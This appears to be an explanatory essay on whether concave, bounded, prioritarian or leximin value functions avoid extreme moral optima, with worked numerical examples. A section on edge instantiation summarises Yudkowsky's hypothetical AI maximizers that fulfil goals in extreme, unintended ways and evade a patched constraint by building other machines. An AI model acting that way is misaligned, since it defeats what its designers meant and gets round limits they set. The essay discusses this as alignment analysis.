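# Do bounded, concave and prioritarian value functions prevent extreme moral optima?

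## Extreme optima and the four kinds of function proposed against them

In ethics and economics, a value function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better. Maximizing a value function means bringing about the available outcome with the highest number. The best-known moral theory of this form is utilitarianism, which adds up the welfare of everyone in an outcome, where welfare means how well a life goes for the person who lives it. In most everyday choices, maximizing leads to unremarkable advice. But when the range of options is wide enough, the top-ranked outcome can be an extreme optimum, meaning one that most people would reject as lopsided or monstrous, such as a world where all resources go to one very happy creature.

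Philosophers and economists have proposed four main changes to the value function that might prevent extreme optima. Value can rise more and more slowly as its inputs grow, it can have an upper bound, benefits to worse-off people can carry extra weight, or the worst-off person can take strict priority over everyone else. The choice among them matters more when an agent can bring about a wider range of outcomes. A small charity that follows a flawed function will rarely come near its worst implications because it lacks the means, but a much more powerful state or AI system could bring about more of them.

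### Why sums run to the corners

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the political philosopher Robert Nozick pictures utilitarian choice as a table. Each row stands for a policy, each column for an individual, and each entry for the welfare that the policy brings that individual. The utilitarian adds up each row and picks the one with the largest sum, regardless of how the welfare is distributed among individuals.

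Suppose an agent has 100 units of some resource to divide among Ada, Ben and Cal, who turn each unit into 1, 2 and 3 units of welfare respectively. An equal split produces 200 units of welfare. Giving everything to Cal produces 300, the most possible, because each unit moved from Cal to Ben loses one unit of welfare and each unit moved to Ada loses two. The rates never change, so the best use of the first unit is also the best use of the hundredth. In general, if each person turns the resource into welfare at a different constant rate, total welfare is highest when the whole budget goes to the person with the highest rate. Economists call this a corner solution, an optimum at the limit of what is possible, where at least one claimant gets nothing.

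The size of Cal's advantage does not affect the division. If Cal's rate were 2.001 and Ben's were 2, Cal would still receive all 100 units, which would produce 0.1 units more welfare than giving them all to Ben.

For real people, each further unit of a resource usually adds less welfare than the one before, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. A hungry person, for example, gains more from the first meal of the day than from the fifth. This is a fact about people, so a utilitarian can accept it without changing the moral theory.

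### Four extremes

In the same book, Nozick imagines a utility monster, a being who gains enormously more welfare from any sacrifice by others than they lose. Increasing total welfare would then require sacrificing everyone else to the monster. The monster is like Cal, except that there is no limit on the rate at which it gains welfare.

The Repugnant Conclusion is due to the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the compact version that Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, gives, for any population of people with very high welfare there is a better one in which everyone has very low positive welfare. A large enough number of lives barely worth living makes up for the loss of every excellent one. (Stroppa's Monstrous Conclusion, on which the better population consists of a single person, runs the other way.)

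A bottomless pit is a badly off person who absorbs almost all resources for almost no gain. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, raised the problem using the example of medical procedures that keep patients barely alive, with little satisfaction, but cost so much that the rest of the population is reduced to poverty. A rule that puts the worst off first would apparently require society to pay for these procedures.

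The last extreme concerns risk. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks worth making because it multiplies the payoff by ten and barely lowers the probability. After 50,000 trades the ticket offers 10^50,000 years, with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if, for any sure payoff however good and any probability however tiny, some finite payoff at that probability is better than the sure payoff. Other writers call this fanaticism. A theory is timid if it sometimes lets an agent pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid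 a tiny increase in risk.

The monster and the pit are easy to confuse because in both cases one individual takes nearly all the resources. The monster gains hugely from each unit and may already be better off than anyone else, whereas the pit gains almost nothing and is worse off than everyone else. A change to the value function that keeps resources from the monster because it is well off could direct them to the pit because it is badly off, so a function needs to be checked against both cases.

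### Edge instantiation

Extreme optima also trouble people who design goals for machines. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2016 wiki page *Edge instantiation* is named for a maximizer's tendency to satisfy a stated goal in an extreme, unintended form. He hypothesizes that, for most goals people might write down or teach, the maximum lies at an edge of the space of solutions, at a point that looks weird to the people who set the goal.

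His main example starts from Bill Hibbard's early suggestion of giving AI systems the goal of making humans smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. The goal depends on the number of smiles but not their size, so the system would get the most smiles by making each one as small as possible. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values.

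Patching a goal often moves the problem elsewhere. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, someone tells a machine to fill a cauldron, meaning four buckets of water, and the machine floods the workplace because more water scores higher. The owner then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it stays within the limit and builds other machines that flood the workplace. In Yudkowsky's view, even a goal whose only scores are 0 and 1 allows extreme strategies. He saw three possible solutions: a goal that covers everything people care about, a system that does not optimize hard at any stage of its thinking, or a system that avoids large impacts of every kind. He regarded all three as unsolved problems.

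The smiley faces result from a goal that left out something Hibbard cared about, since he never wanted molecular faces. In the utility monster case, a utilitarian who adds up welfare may have left out nothing that a utilitarian cares about, and the optimum is still extreme. Russell's observation is useful for both cases. A sum of welfare constrains the total but not the distribution, which goes to an extreme. After each repair to the function, the place to look for the next extreme is whatever the function still leaves unconstrained.

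### The functions defined

A concave function is one whose slope falls as its input rises, so for any fixed step d > 0, the gain f(x + d) − f(x) shrinks as x grows. The square root is the standard example. Raising the input from 0 to 1 adds 1, while raising it from 100 to 101 adds only about 0.05. A concave function can still be unbounded, since the square root exceeds any given number for a large enough input.

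A function f is bounded above if there is a number M such that f(x) ≤ M for every x. For example, f(x) = x/(1 + x), defined for x ≥ 0, is 0.5 at x = 1, 0.9 at x = 9 and 0.99 at x = 99, but it never reaches 1. A function is bounded below if there is a number m such that f(x) ≥ m for every x, which for a value function means there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be.

A value function can have an upper bound without a lower one. The function 1 − e^(−x) is concave everywhere and never reaches 1, but it falls from 0.993 at +5 to about −147 at −5. No strictly increasing function that is concave over the whole range, from unlimited misery to unlimited happiness, can have a lower bound, because its slope never shrinks as x decreases. A function with both bounds has to flatten at the bottom, as x/(1 + |x|) does, which gives −0.9 at −9 and −0.99 at −99. Each further unit of suffering then matters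 less than the one before. Beckstead and Thomas are especially skeptical of this, since additional years of bad life do not seem to them to become less bad.

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Adler and Norheim, in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, write it as a sum, V = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ), where w is a person's welfare and the transformation function g is strictly increasing and strictly concave. They illustrate it with a case from Thomas Nagel, with numbers added by Parfit. A parent of two children can move to a city, where the healthy child would have welfare 20 and the sick one 10, or to a suburb, where they would have 25 and 9. Total welfare is higher in the suburb, 34 to 30.

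The prioritarian ranking depends on g. With the square root, the suburb still scores higher, 8.00 to 7.63. The function g(w) = −1/w, defined for positive welfare, bends more sharply, and with it the city scores slightly higher, −0.150 to −0.151. Prioritarianism is therefore a family of functions, which Adler and Norheim describe as running from near-utilitarianism, with almost no priority for the worse off, to something close to absolute priority.

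Leximin gives absolute priority to the worse off. It orders the people in each outcome from worst off to best off and selects the outcome with the higher welfare at the first position where the two orderings differ. In symbols, x is better than y if x₍ₖ₎ > y₍ₖ₎ at the first k where they differ. Gibson, in *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, gives the example of (6, 6, 2) against (55, 5, 2). The worst-off people tie at 2 and the next have 6 and 5, so leximin selects the first outcome. Maximin, a simpler rule that compares only the worst-off people, ranks the two outcomes equally. In Nagel's case leximin selects the city, because 10 is more than 9, and it would do so even if the healthy child stood to gain 5,000 units in the suburb.

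Leximin is not strictly a value function because, as Adler and Norheim point out, no numerical score can summarize its ranking. It still ranks outcomes, so an optimizer can follow it, and it can have extreme optima too.

### Where the curve sits

"Concave" and "bounded" describe shapes. They do not say what goes into the function, and there are four candidates:

- the resources a person receives, so that welfare rises more slowly as resources pile up;
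- each person's welfare, as in prioritarianism, before the adding;
- the value of the whole world, after the adding;
- the difference one agent makes, counted from a baseline such as what would happen if the agent did nothing.

An example with two people shows how much the choice matters. An optimizer has 100 units of a resource to divide between Ada, who turns each unit into 9 units of welfare, and Ben, who turns each into 1. The table shows the best division when the same square root is applied in different places, with a for Ada's share and b for Ben's.

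| Where the square root sits | What the optimizer maximizes | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 9a + b | 100 | 0 |
| Resources | 9√a + √b | 98.8 | 1.2 |
| Each person's welfare | √(9a) + √b | 90 | 10 |
| The whole world, or the difference made | √(9a + b) | 100 | 0 |

The last row holds for any increasing curve. If one total is larger than another, its square root is also larger, and so is its value under an increasing function that never reaches its upper bound. Applying such a curve to the total therefore doesn't change the ranking when the agent knows what each option will bring, and the utility monster still gets the resources. The curve can change a decision only when outcomes are uncertain.

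Under risk, applying a curved function to the whole world's welfare can rank options differently from applying it to the difference an agent makes. Suppose an agent can add 100 units of welfare for certain or take an even chance of adding 300. If we take the square root of the world's total and nobody else exists, the sure thing has the higher expected value, 10 to 8.7. If distant strangers already enjoy 10,000 units between them, the gamble has the higher expected value, 100.74 to 100.50, although nothing the agent does affects the strangers. If we take the square root of the difference made instead, the strangers' welfare doesn't enter the calculation and the sure thing wins in both cases. But two agents with different baselines can then rank the same pair of prospects differently. Adler and Norheim consider it an advantage of both utilitarianism and prioritarianism that the calculation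 can leave out people whom a policy does not affect. They call this property separability, and a curved function of the whole world's welfare lacks it under risk.

Writers on the long-term future often use "bounded" to describe the value of the whole world. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of an essay on how difficult a near-best future would be to reach, sorts ethical views by how the greatest achievable value grows with total resources. On unbounded views, such as risk-neutral total utilitarianism, enough happy people can produce any quantity of value. Calling value "bounded" in this sense does not specify how it should be distributed.

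### A test in four steps

Any of these functions can go through the same procedure:

1. Write down the options: who can receive what, how large the budget is, and which chances are on offer.
2. Find the option that the function ranks highest.
3. Push one parameter toward infinity, such as the best recipient's efficiency, the number of people, the cost of helping the worst off or the size of a prize.
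4. See which extreme returns.

The third step is needed because a function can produce a moderate answer at one setting of the numbers and a monstrous one at another. Ben's 10 units in the table, for example, depend on Ada's rate being 9. Yudkowsky similarly warns that a machine with few options may find only normal-looking solutions, then move to extreme ones after it gains new options or learns to search more widely.

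The plain sum of welfare leads to the utility monster, the Repugnant Conclusion and the reckless bet. It gives all resources to one person as soon as that person converts them into welfare slightly better than everyone else. Ten billion people at welfare 100 have a total of one trillion, so more than 100 trillion people at welfare 0.01 rank above them. A prize with probability p ranks above a sure payoff once it is more than 1/p times as valuable, and prizes can grow without limit because more happy lives always add to the total. The plain sum does avoid the bottomless pit, because impoverishing a whole population to give one patient slightly more welfare lowers the total, and a more expensive treatment lowers it further. The pit arises from giving priority to the worst off, which is one of the proposed remedies.

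### The case for accepting some extreme optima

An optimum that looks strange may still be right. Edge instantiation is a failure only if the stated goal differs from what is valuable. One of Yudkowsky's premises is that human values are complex. If they were extremely simple, he writes, people could specify them in full, and the most extreme high-scoring strategy would be what they wanted. A utilitarian believes that the rule for combining people's welfare is that simple, so for a utilitarian a corner solution correctly identifies the best outcome, and the shock it causes needs a separate explanation.

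In Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues' *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), 29 philosophers and economists agreed that a theory is not inadequate merely because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, though they disagreed about why. Some doubt the intuition that the conclusion is repugnant, because nobody can picture such large populations and people are bad at compounding small numbers. People may also imagine themselves among those who lose out, or mistake a life barely worth living for a bad one. Parfit himself wrote late in his career that it had been a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seemed implausible.

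Some of the 29 authors offer the more practical defense that the vast population may never be a real option, so theories that imply the conclusion could agree with their rivals in every feasible choice. This defense is weaker for a powerful optimizer, because its range of feasible choices is what makes extremes a worry.

The utility monster has drawn similar replies. One standard response, which Richard Yetter Chappell set out in a blog post, *Negative Utility Monsters* (2018), is that nobody manages to imagine the monster. The outcome does not even seem good, which suggests that people are not picturing welfare high enough to outweigh everyone else's suffering. His later paper of the same title starts the monster off in massive suffering instead of bliss. The intuition may then reverse, since great relief for such a creature plausibly should outweigh smaller harms to others. If he is right,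 people object to concentrating resources on an individual who is already well off, not to concentrating them on one individual as such. In *Num Nums* (2021), which quotes the paper's conclusion, Chappell suggests that ordinary prioritarian intuitions may explain the difference. This only partly answers the objection to utilitarianism, since a prioritarian would treat the two monsters differently and a utilitarian would not.

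Recklessness has the strongest defense of this kind, because avoiding it provably has a drawback. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A timid theory holds that at some point no payoff, however large, is worth a slight extra risk. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. The argument follows the devil's trades. If some increase in payoff can always make up for a small loss of probability, and betterness is transitive, then the whole chain of trades is an improvement, and it ends in the reckless bet.

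## Check whether diminishing returns to resources are enough

The mildest defense against corner solutions leaves the moral theory unchanged and relies on diminishing marginal utility. If an extra unit of income benefits people less the richer they are, moving income from a rich person to a poor one usually raises total welfare, so a utilitarian will spread income around without valuing equality for its own sake. Economists developed this argument and clarified the conditions it needs between the 1870s and the 1940s.

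### From Edgeworth to Lerner

Edgeworth (1879), in *The Hedonical Calculus*, looked for the distribution of wealth that produces the greatest happiness. He mainly assumes that pleasure rises more slowly as a person's means increase. He first gives everyone just enough to reach the zero point of happiness, then hands out the rest in small increments, each to whoever will gain the most from it. The first increment goes to someone with the greatest capacity for happiness, meaning a person who gets more pleasure than others both from any given amount and from any extra increment. The next goes to a different person of the same capacity, because the first recipient would now gain slightly less. Eventually an increment does more good for someone of slightly lower capacity, so people further down the scale begin to receive increments too. People of equal capacity end up with equal shares, and people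 of greater capacity with larger ones.

Edgeworth was comfortable with the inequality. He believed that capacity for pleasure rises with evolution, and he used this to justify the privileges of birth, talent and the male sex on utilitarian grounds. He even preferred giving extra votes to people with more capacity for happiness over equal suffrage. He admitted that some of these applications rested on supposed differences in capacity, which nobody had measured. But his reasoning uses diminishing returns throughout, and it still supports inequality wherever people differ in capacity.

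Pigou, a later Cambridge economist, drew a more egalitarian conclusion in *The Economics of Welfare*. He argued that moving income from a rich person to a poor person "of similar temperament" must increase total satisfaction, provided national income doesn't shrink, because it satisfies more intense wants at the expense of less intense ones. He conceded that the argument would be seriously doubtful if the rich were inherently better at turning income into satisfaction. He replied that someone who has long been poor may waste a sudden windfall, but people develop the capacity to enjoy a higher income if it lasts, especially into a new generation. This reply addresses differences caused by poverty, but not cases where a person's body or mind makes income permanently less useful to them.

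Abba Lerner, in *The Economics of Control* (1944), tried to justify an equal split of income even among people who differ in how much satisfaction they get from it. Suppose a planner knows that people differ in this way but has no idea who gets more. An unequal split is then as likely to favor the wrong person as the right one, and because returns diminish, favoring the wrong person lowers total satisfaction by more than favoring the right one raises it. Meade (1945), in *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, called the proof interesting and elegant.

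Suppose one of two people gets √x units of welfare from x units of income, the other gets 3√x, and the planner can't tell which is which. Splitting 100 units equally produces 28.3 units of welfare either way. Splitting them 90 to 10 produces 31.6 if the larger share goes to the more efficient person and 19.0 if it doesn't, for an average of 25.3. But the equal split is best only while the planner has no evidence about who is more efficient. At 60% confidence, the best split is about 60 to 40, and at certainty it is 90 to 10.

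In *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, Friedman (1947) criticized this weakness. He first made the proof rigorous by replacing the planner's ignorance with the statistical assumption that people's incomes are unrelated to their capacity for enjoying them. If we sort people by capacity, every group then has the same average income. People within a group have the same capacity, so it is best to divide the group's income equally. Everyone then has the same income, because the average is the same in every group.

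Friedman then argued that the same analysis would justify inequality if someone invented a way to measure people's capacity for satisfaction. Suppose the technique identified a hundred Americans who were such efficient "pleasure machines" that maximizing total satisfaction meant giving each of them ten thousand times the income of the next most efficient person. Friedman, who credited the argument to the economist Henry Simons, doubted that Lerner would accept this. He thought Lerner's analysis discredited total satisfaction as a goal and suggested that equality was more fundamental.

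Other critics rejected the step from ignorance to equal odds, arguing that nothing follows from complete ignorance. In *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity*, Stewart (2021) tests how much Lerner's conclusion depends on that step by having the planner consider every possible assignment of probabilities instead of only equal ones. The equal split remains permissible under a fairly wide range of decision rules, but some of those rules also permit distributions that look very unjust. This dispute matters less for a powerful optimizer than Friedman's objection, because such an agent may be able to find out who has which capacity.

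### The condition for a mixed optimum

Suppose an agent divides B units between Amy and Max, with a units for Amy and m for Max. Their welfare is u(a) and v(m), and both functions are increasing and concave. The slopes u′(a) and v′(m) measure how much a small extra amount would add for each of them. If both people have something and u′(a) is larger than v′(m), moving a little from Max to Amy raises the total. If it is smaller, moving a little from Amy to Max does. So at an optimum where both receive something, the marginal gains must be equal:

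u′(a) = v′(m), with a + m = B.

Sometimes no division satisfies this condition. If u′(0) ≤ v′(B), Amy's first unit would add no more than Max's last unit of the whole budget. No transfer to Amy can then raise the total, so Max keeps everything. A mixed optimum therefore requires each person's first unit to add more than the other's last unit would if the other had the whole budget.

For example, suppose we divide 100 units between Amy, whose welfare from a units is ln(a), and Max, whose welfare from m units is 9 ln(m). Total welfare is highest when the slopes, 1/a and 9/m, are equal. This happens when m = 9a, so Amy gets 10 units and Max gets 90. The logarithm prevents a corner, where one person gets everything, because its slope grows without limit as a share approaches zero. When Amy has almost nothing, giving her slightly more adds more to total welfare than giving it to Max. But the optimum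 can still be close to a corner. If we raise Max's multiplier from 9 to 999, Amy gets only 0.1 units.

Now let Amy's welfare be 1 − e^(−a/k) and Max's 1 − e^(−9m/k). Both functions are concave and neither ever reaches 1. Returns diminish more slowly when the constant k is larger, so a person needs more units to get close to 1. Setting the slopes equal gives 9m − a = k ln 9. Since a = 100 − m, this becomes m ≈ 10 + 0.22k, up to a maximum of 100.

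| k | Amy's share | Max's share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87.8 | 12.2 |
| 100 | 68.0 | 32.0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100 |

At k = 10, Max gets the smaller share because 12 units bring him almost to his limit and the rest do more good for Amy. At k = 1,000, the formula gives him 230 units, but the agent has only 100, so Max gets them all. His last unit still does about 3.7 times as much good as Amy's first would. Max starts getting everything at a k of about 410. Curved and bounded welfare functions can therefore leave one person with nothing.

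The same thing happens if k stays fixed and the budget shrinks. At k = 100, Max takes everything once the budget falls below about 24 units. By contrast, Edgeworth held that in a famine even people of unequal capacity should get equal shares. But he assumed that having nothing means infinite pain, whereas Amy's first unit has only a finite value. His assumption is more plausible for the food that keeps people alive than for a surplus after everyone has enough. Even under his assumption, the shares need not become equal in proportion. With the logarithms above, Max gets nine times as much as Amy at every budget, so shrinking the budget narrows only the gap in units.

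Recipients can also be more efficient either by approaching their limit faster or by having a higher limit. In the table, Max approaches the limit nine times faster than Amy, but they share the same limit. Making him much faster eventually reduces his share. At k = 1,000, if he converted resources a thousand times faster than Amy, he would get only 7 units, because these would take him almost to his limit. Raising his limit instead increases his share. If his welfare is H(1 − e^(−m/k)) and Amy's is 1 − e^(−a/k), he gets 50 + (k/2) ln H units, up to the full budget. At k = 10, he gets everything once his limit is about 22,000 times hers.

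A recipient who starts with a low rate of gain can end up with nearly everything if that rate never falls. *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* (Barta 2021) describes a case in which other people have priority only until their returns drop to the monster's constant rate. Suppose Amy gets √a units of welfare from a units of resources, and Max gets 0.05 from every unit he receives. Amy's marginal gain falls to 0.05 at 100 units, so total welfare is highest when she gets the first 100 and Max gets the rest. He gets nothing from a budget of 100 and 99.99% of a budget of a million. As the budget grows, the division depends more on whose returns diminish most slowly.

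### Sen's disabled person

Diminishing returns can also prevent a corner solution and still send resources in what looks like the wrong direction. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, considers a disabled person who gets half as much welfare from any given income as someone else does. If the disabled person's welfare is √a and the other person's is 2√m, where a and m are their incomes and add up to 100, total welfare is highest when the disabled person gets 20 and the other gets 80. Their welfare is then 4.5 and 17.9, compared with 7.1 and 14.1 under an equal split. The disabled person ends up with less welfare both because he gets less from any given income and because he receives less income.

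Bernard Williams, writing about Sen in the London Review of Books, points out that people differ in their capacity to convert resources into worthwhile or satisfying activity. If a disability makes extra money more useful, for instance because it would pay for a wheelchair, a utilitarian will direct money toward the disabled person. In Sen's example, the disability makes money less useful. Giving this person 80 units would bring both people's welfare to 8.9 but cut the total from 22.4 to 17.9, so a utilitarian has no reason to do it. Giving his welfare more weight because it is low could change the result, but that means changing the moral theory.

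The two people in the example differ by a factor of two and both have ordinary diminishing returns, so nobody can dismiss the example as unimaginable, which is the usual reply to Nozick's utility monster.

### Nozick's monster and Parfit's reply

Diminishing returns do not protect against Nozick's utility monster. It gains more from any sacrifice than others lose, so even its last unit of resources is always worth more than the first unit given to anyone else. Barta models it as a recipient with a high and constant rate of gain. Friedman's pleasure machines raised much the same problem 27 years before *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, though they take enormous shares but leave something for everyone else.

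Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a passage that Barta quotes. For the monster's gains to outweigh everyone else's sacrifice, its quality of life would have to be millions of times as high as that of anyone we know. Parfit compared this gap to the one between the best human lives and those of barely conscious creatures, such as Plato's contented oysters. He thought people could not imagine the monster's life "even in the dimmest way", which casts doubt on the example's force. He also called the monster a deep impossibility, since it would require major changes to the laws of nature, but he allowed that imagined cases can partly test moral principles.

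In *The Monstrous Conclusion*, Stroppa finds the reply unconvincing for several reasons. The vast numbers in the Repugnant Conclusion are also hard to imagine, yet Parfit took that conclusion seriously. People can understand the claim that no amount of welfare for one individual would be enough, even if they can't picture the amounts. It isn't clear why the laws of nature should limit how much welfare someone can have. And if more time at the same quality keeps adding the same value, the monster's life might be fairly mundane at any given moment but extremely long.

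The argument about long lives is the most damaging. Parfit's comparison with oysters concerns the quality of a life, but we can understand a very long succession of good days without imagining an incomprehensible kind of bliss. Some philosophers hold that a happy life can't get better beyond a certain length, which would put an upper limit on each individual's welfare, but Stroppa isn't persuaded that anyone has established such a limit. It would block his Monstrous Conclusion, which requires one being's welfare to exceed that of any population, however large. But it may not help when scarce resources are being divided. In the row for k = 1,000, Max gets everything while his welfare is still well below his limit.

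Barta also suggests dismissing the monster because it demands infinite resources, which nobody can supply, and morality can't require the impossible. But he concedes that this doesn't rule out a monster that demands all existing resources and no more.

### Digital minds as efficient recipients

Parfit's reply also assumed that nobody would ever meet a utility monster. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that people might one day build one. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They assume that an AI system with the right design could be conscious, and they describe nine ways in which digital minds could produce more welfare per unit of resources than humans do. One depends on creating a great many minds, but several others could apply to a single mind.

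One way a digital mind could keep benefiting from more resources is by running faster. Shulman and Bostrom expect that, given enough hardware, it could think thousands and perhaps millions of times faster than a human, and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year. They think experienced time is the right measure of how much a mind gains from a longer life. Running faster requires more hardware, but at low speeds the gains would be close to proportional to its cost, and returns would diminish only as the hardware approached its technical limits.

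Digital minds could also lack the mechanisms that make returns diminish for humans. Hunger regulates the pleasure of eating, and boredom and tolerance reduce the pleasure of anything repeated. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that designers could loosen these restrictions. Ng (1997) had earlier suggested that brain stimulation might give humans intense pleasure without diminishing marginal utility. If either idea is right, Edgeworth's postulate, drawn from everyday experience, describes evolved human minds and need not hold for others.

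Engineered pleasures might be stronger too. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its future chances to reproduce, but no single meal affects reproduction that much. Evolution may therefore have given humans more intense pains than pleasures, and Shulman and Bostrom think that engineers could create pleasures as strong as the worst torments. They consider bliss entirely beyond human experience more speculative. For theories that equate welfare with getting what one wants, they describe minds with preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist.

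*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper conflates one individual outweighing humans with many individuals doing so collectively. The objection is fair. In one of the paper's examples, the energy that sustains one human for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as many months of life. This is a reason to favor the ten minds even if none of them is a utility monster in Nozick's sense. The objection doesn't apply to the arguments about speed, boredom and intensity, because they concern what a single mind can gain.

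So Parfit's reply is still a good reason to distrust intuitions about bliss far beyond human experience, including the stronger forms of digital pleasure, but it doesn't rule out a fast mind with ordinary good experiences. A mind running a million times faster than a human would have a million times as much good experience per calendar year, even if no moment were better than a good human one. Because the extra speed requires extra hardware, such a mind need not gain much more from its first unit of resources than a human does. It resembles Barta's recipient with a constant rate, who receives almost everything when the budget is large. This conclusion depends on digital minds being conscious and on additional experienced time continuing to add value, and both are uncertain.

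Shulman and Bostrom write that once super-beneficiaries exist, simple utilitarianism implies that humanity ought, assuming perfect compliance, to transfer all its resources to them and perish, unless humans are still useful as a means. They propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. A total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human perspective it might be over 90% as good as humans keeping everything, given the enormous wealth that digital minds would make possible.

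Diminishing returns explain why humans would lose so little under the compromise, since a tiny part of an astronomical fortune can provide most of what people want from it. But they don't guarantee that an agent maximizing total welfare would choose the compromise. Such an agent would give humans 0.01% of the resources only if that share added at least as much welfare there as it would with the super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom support the compromise for reasons other than maximizing total welfare, namely the chance that one's moral theory is wrong, respect for other moral views, and the practical advantages of avoiding conflict.

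## Choose how much extra weight the worse off get

Under diminishing returns, Sen's disabled person got a fifth of the income and had a quarter of the other person's welfare. Prioritarians can change that result by giving extra weight to the worse off, but their view doesn't specify how much. Parfit, whose 1991 lecture made the view prominent among philosophers, wrote that large enough benefits to the better off could outweigh benefits to the worse off. To decide what is enough, he wrote, "we must simply use our judgement". Nebel and Stefánsson (2022), in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, quote the remark and agree that a prioritarian has no obvious alternative. But anyone who programs an optimizer to follow the view has to turn that judgment into a specific curve.

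In this section, every option contains the same people. Welfare means a person's welfare over a whole life, as in the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*.

### The power family

The most widely endorsed prioritarian curves come from the power family:

g(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1−γ) if γ ≠ 1, and g(w) = ln(w) if γ = 1.

The number γ (gamma) sets how much priority the worse off get. At γ = 0 the formula is the plain sum of welfare. The square root used earlier corresponds to γ = 0.5, and −1/w to γ = 2. As Adler and Norheim recount, the economist Anthony Atkinson arrived at this form in 1970 while seeking a measure of income inequality that would stay the same if everyone's income grew by the same percentage. Later writers replaced income with welfare and called the resulting rankings Atkinson functions.

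The slope of g at welfare level w is w^(−γ), which is the weight given to a small gain at that level. If one person has half as much welfare as another, a small gain to them therefore gets 2^γ times the weight, which is about 1.4 times at γ = 0.5, twice at γ = 1 and four times at γ = 2.

Atkinson also offered a way to interpret these numbers, which is to find the level of welfare that would be exactly as good as a given unequal distribution if everyone had it. Suppose two people have 100 and 10, an average of 55. The equally good common level is 43.3 at γ = 0.5, 31.6 at γ = 1 and 18.2 at γ = 2. A prioritarian with γ = 2 would therefore give up to two thirds of all welfare to make these two people equal. As γ rises further, the common level falls toward 10, the welfare of the worse-off person, and the ranking approaches leximin.

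### Dividing resources between two people

In the first section's example, Ada turned each unit of a resource into 9 units of welfare and Ben turned each into 1. Let Ada's rate now be r. Then a units give Ada welfare ra, and b units give Ben welfare b. The prioritarian maximizes g(ra) + g(b), where a + b = 100.

At the best division, moving a little of the resource from one person to the other makes no difference. An extra unit adds r units to Ada's welfare, each with weight (ra)^(−γ), and one unit to Ben's, with weight b^(−γ). Setting these equal gives

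r · (ra)^(−γ) = b^(−γ), so a/b = r^((1−γ)/γ).

For r = 9 the results are:

| γ | Ada's units | Ben's units | Ada's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 810 | 10 | 820 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| 2 | 25 | 75 | 225 | 75 | 300 |
| Limit as γ grows | 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 180 |

At γ = 1 the two people get equal resources, even though Ada uses them nine times as well. Ada gets more than Ben when γ is below 1 and less when it is above 1. She still has more welfare than Ben at every finite γ, because the ratio of her welfare to his is r^(1/γ), which is always above 1.

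The same threshold applies in Sen's case. The welfare functions are again √a for the disabled person and 2√m for the other, and the ratio m/a is 4^((1−γ)/(1+γ)). The disabled person gets 20 of the 100 units at γ = 0, 39 at γ = 0.5, 50 at γ = 1 and 61 at γ = 2. A prioritarian who thinks a disabled person should get more than an equal share, even when the disability makes money less useful to them, needs a γ above 1.

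### Making one person far more efficient

The table for r = 9 looks moderate everywhere except at γ = 0. The third step of the test asks what happens as r grows. Here is Ben's share of the 100 units:

| γ | r = 9 | r = 100 | r = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 43.9 | 37.5 | 17.7 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 55.0 | 60.3 | 77.8 |
| 2 | 75 | 90.9 | 99.9 |

For any γ below 1, Ben's share falls toward zero as Ada becomes more efficient, so she is a utility monster again. His share never reaches zero if γ is positive, because g is then infinitely steep at zero. For any γ above 1, Ada's share falls toward zero instead. The shares change slowly when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.9, Ben still gets almost 18 units even when Ada is a million times as efficient as he is.

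The switch happens because the curve changes shape at γ = 1. If γ is below 1, g starts at zero and rises without limit. Leaving Ben with nothing is then a finite loss, which Ada's gains can outweigh if she is efficient enough. If γ is above 1, g stays below zero however high welfare rises, and it falls without limit as welfare approaches zero. Ada's gains can then add only a finite amount, while the loss grows without limit as Ben's welfare approaches zero. At γ = 1, g is the logarithm, which has no limit in either direction. Since ln(ra) = ln(r) + ln(a), Ada's efficiency only adds a constant to her score and doesn't affect how much of the resource she should get.

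So a prioritarian function from this family protects Ben from an arbitrarily efficient rival only if γ is at least 1. If γ is above 1, the moral value of each person's welfare has an upper bound, although welfare itself can keep rising.

Ada can still do very well under this protection, even though her share is tiny. With r equal to a million and γ = 2, she gets a tenth of a unit, which gives her welfare of 99,900, while Ben has 99.9, an outcome few people would call monstrous.

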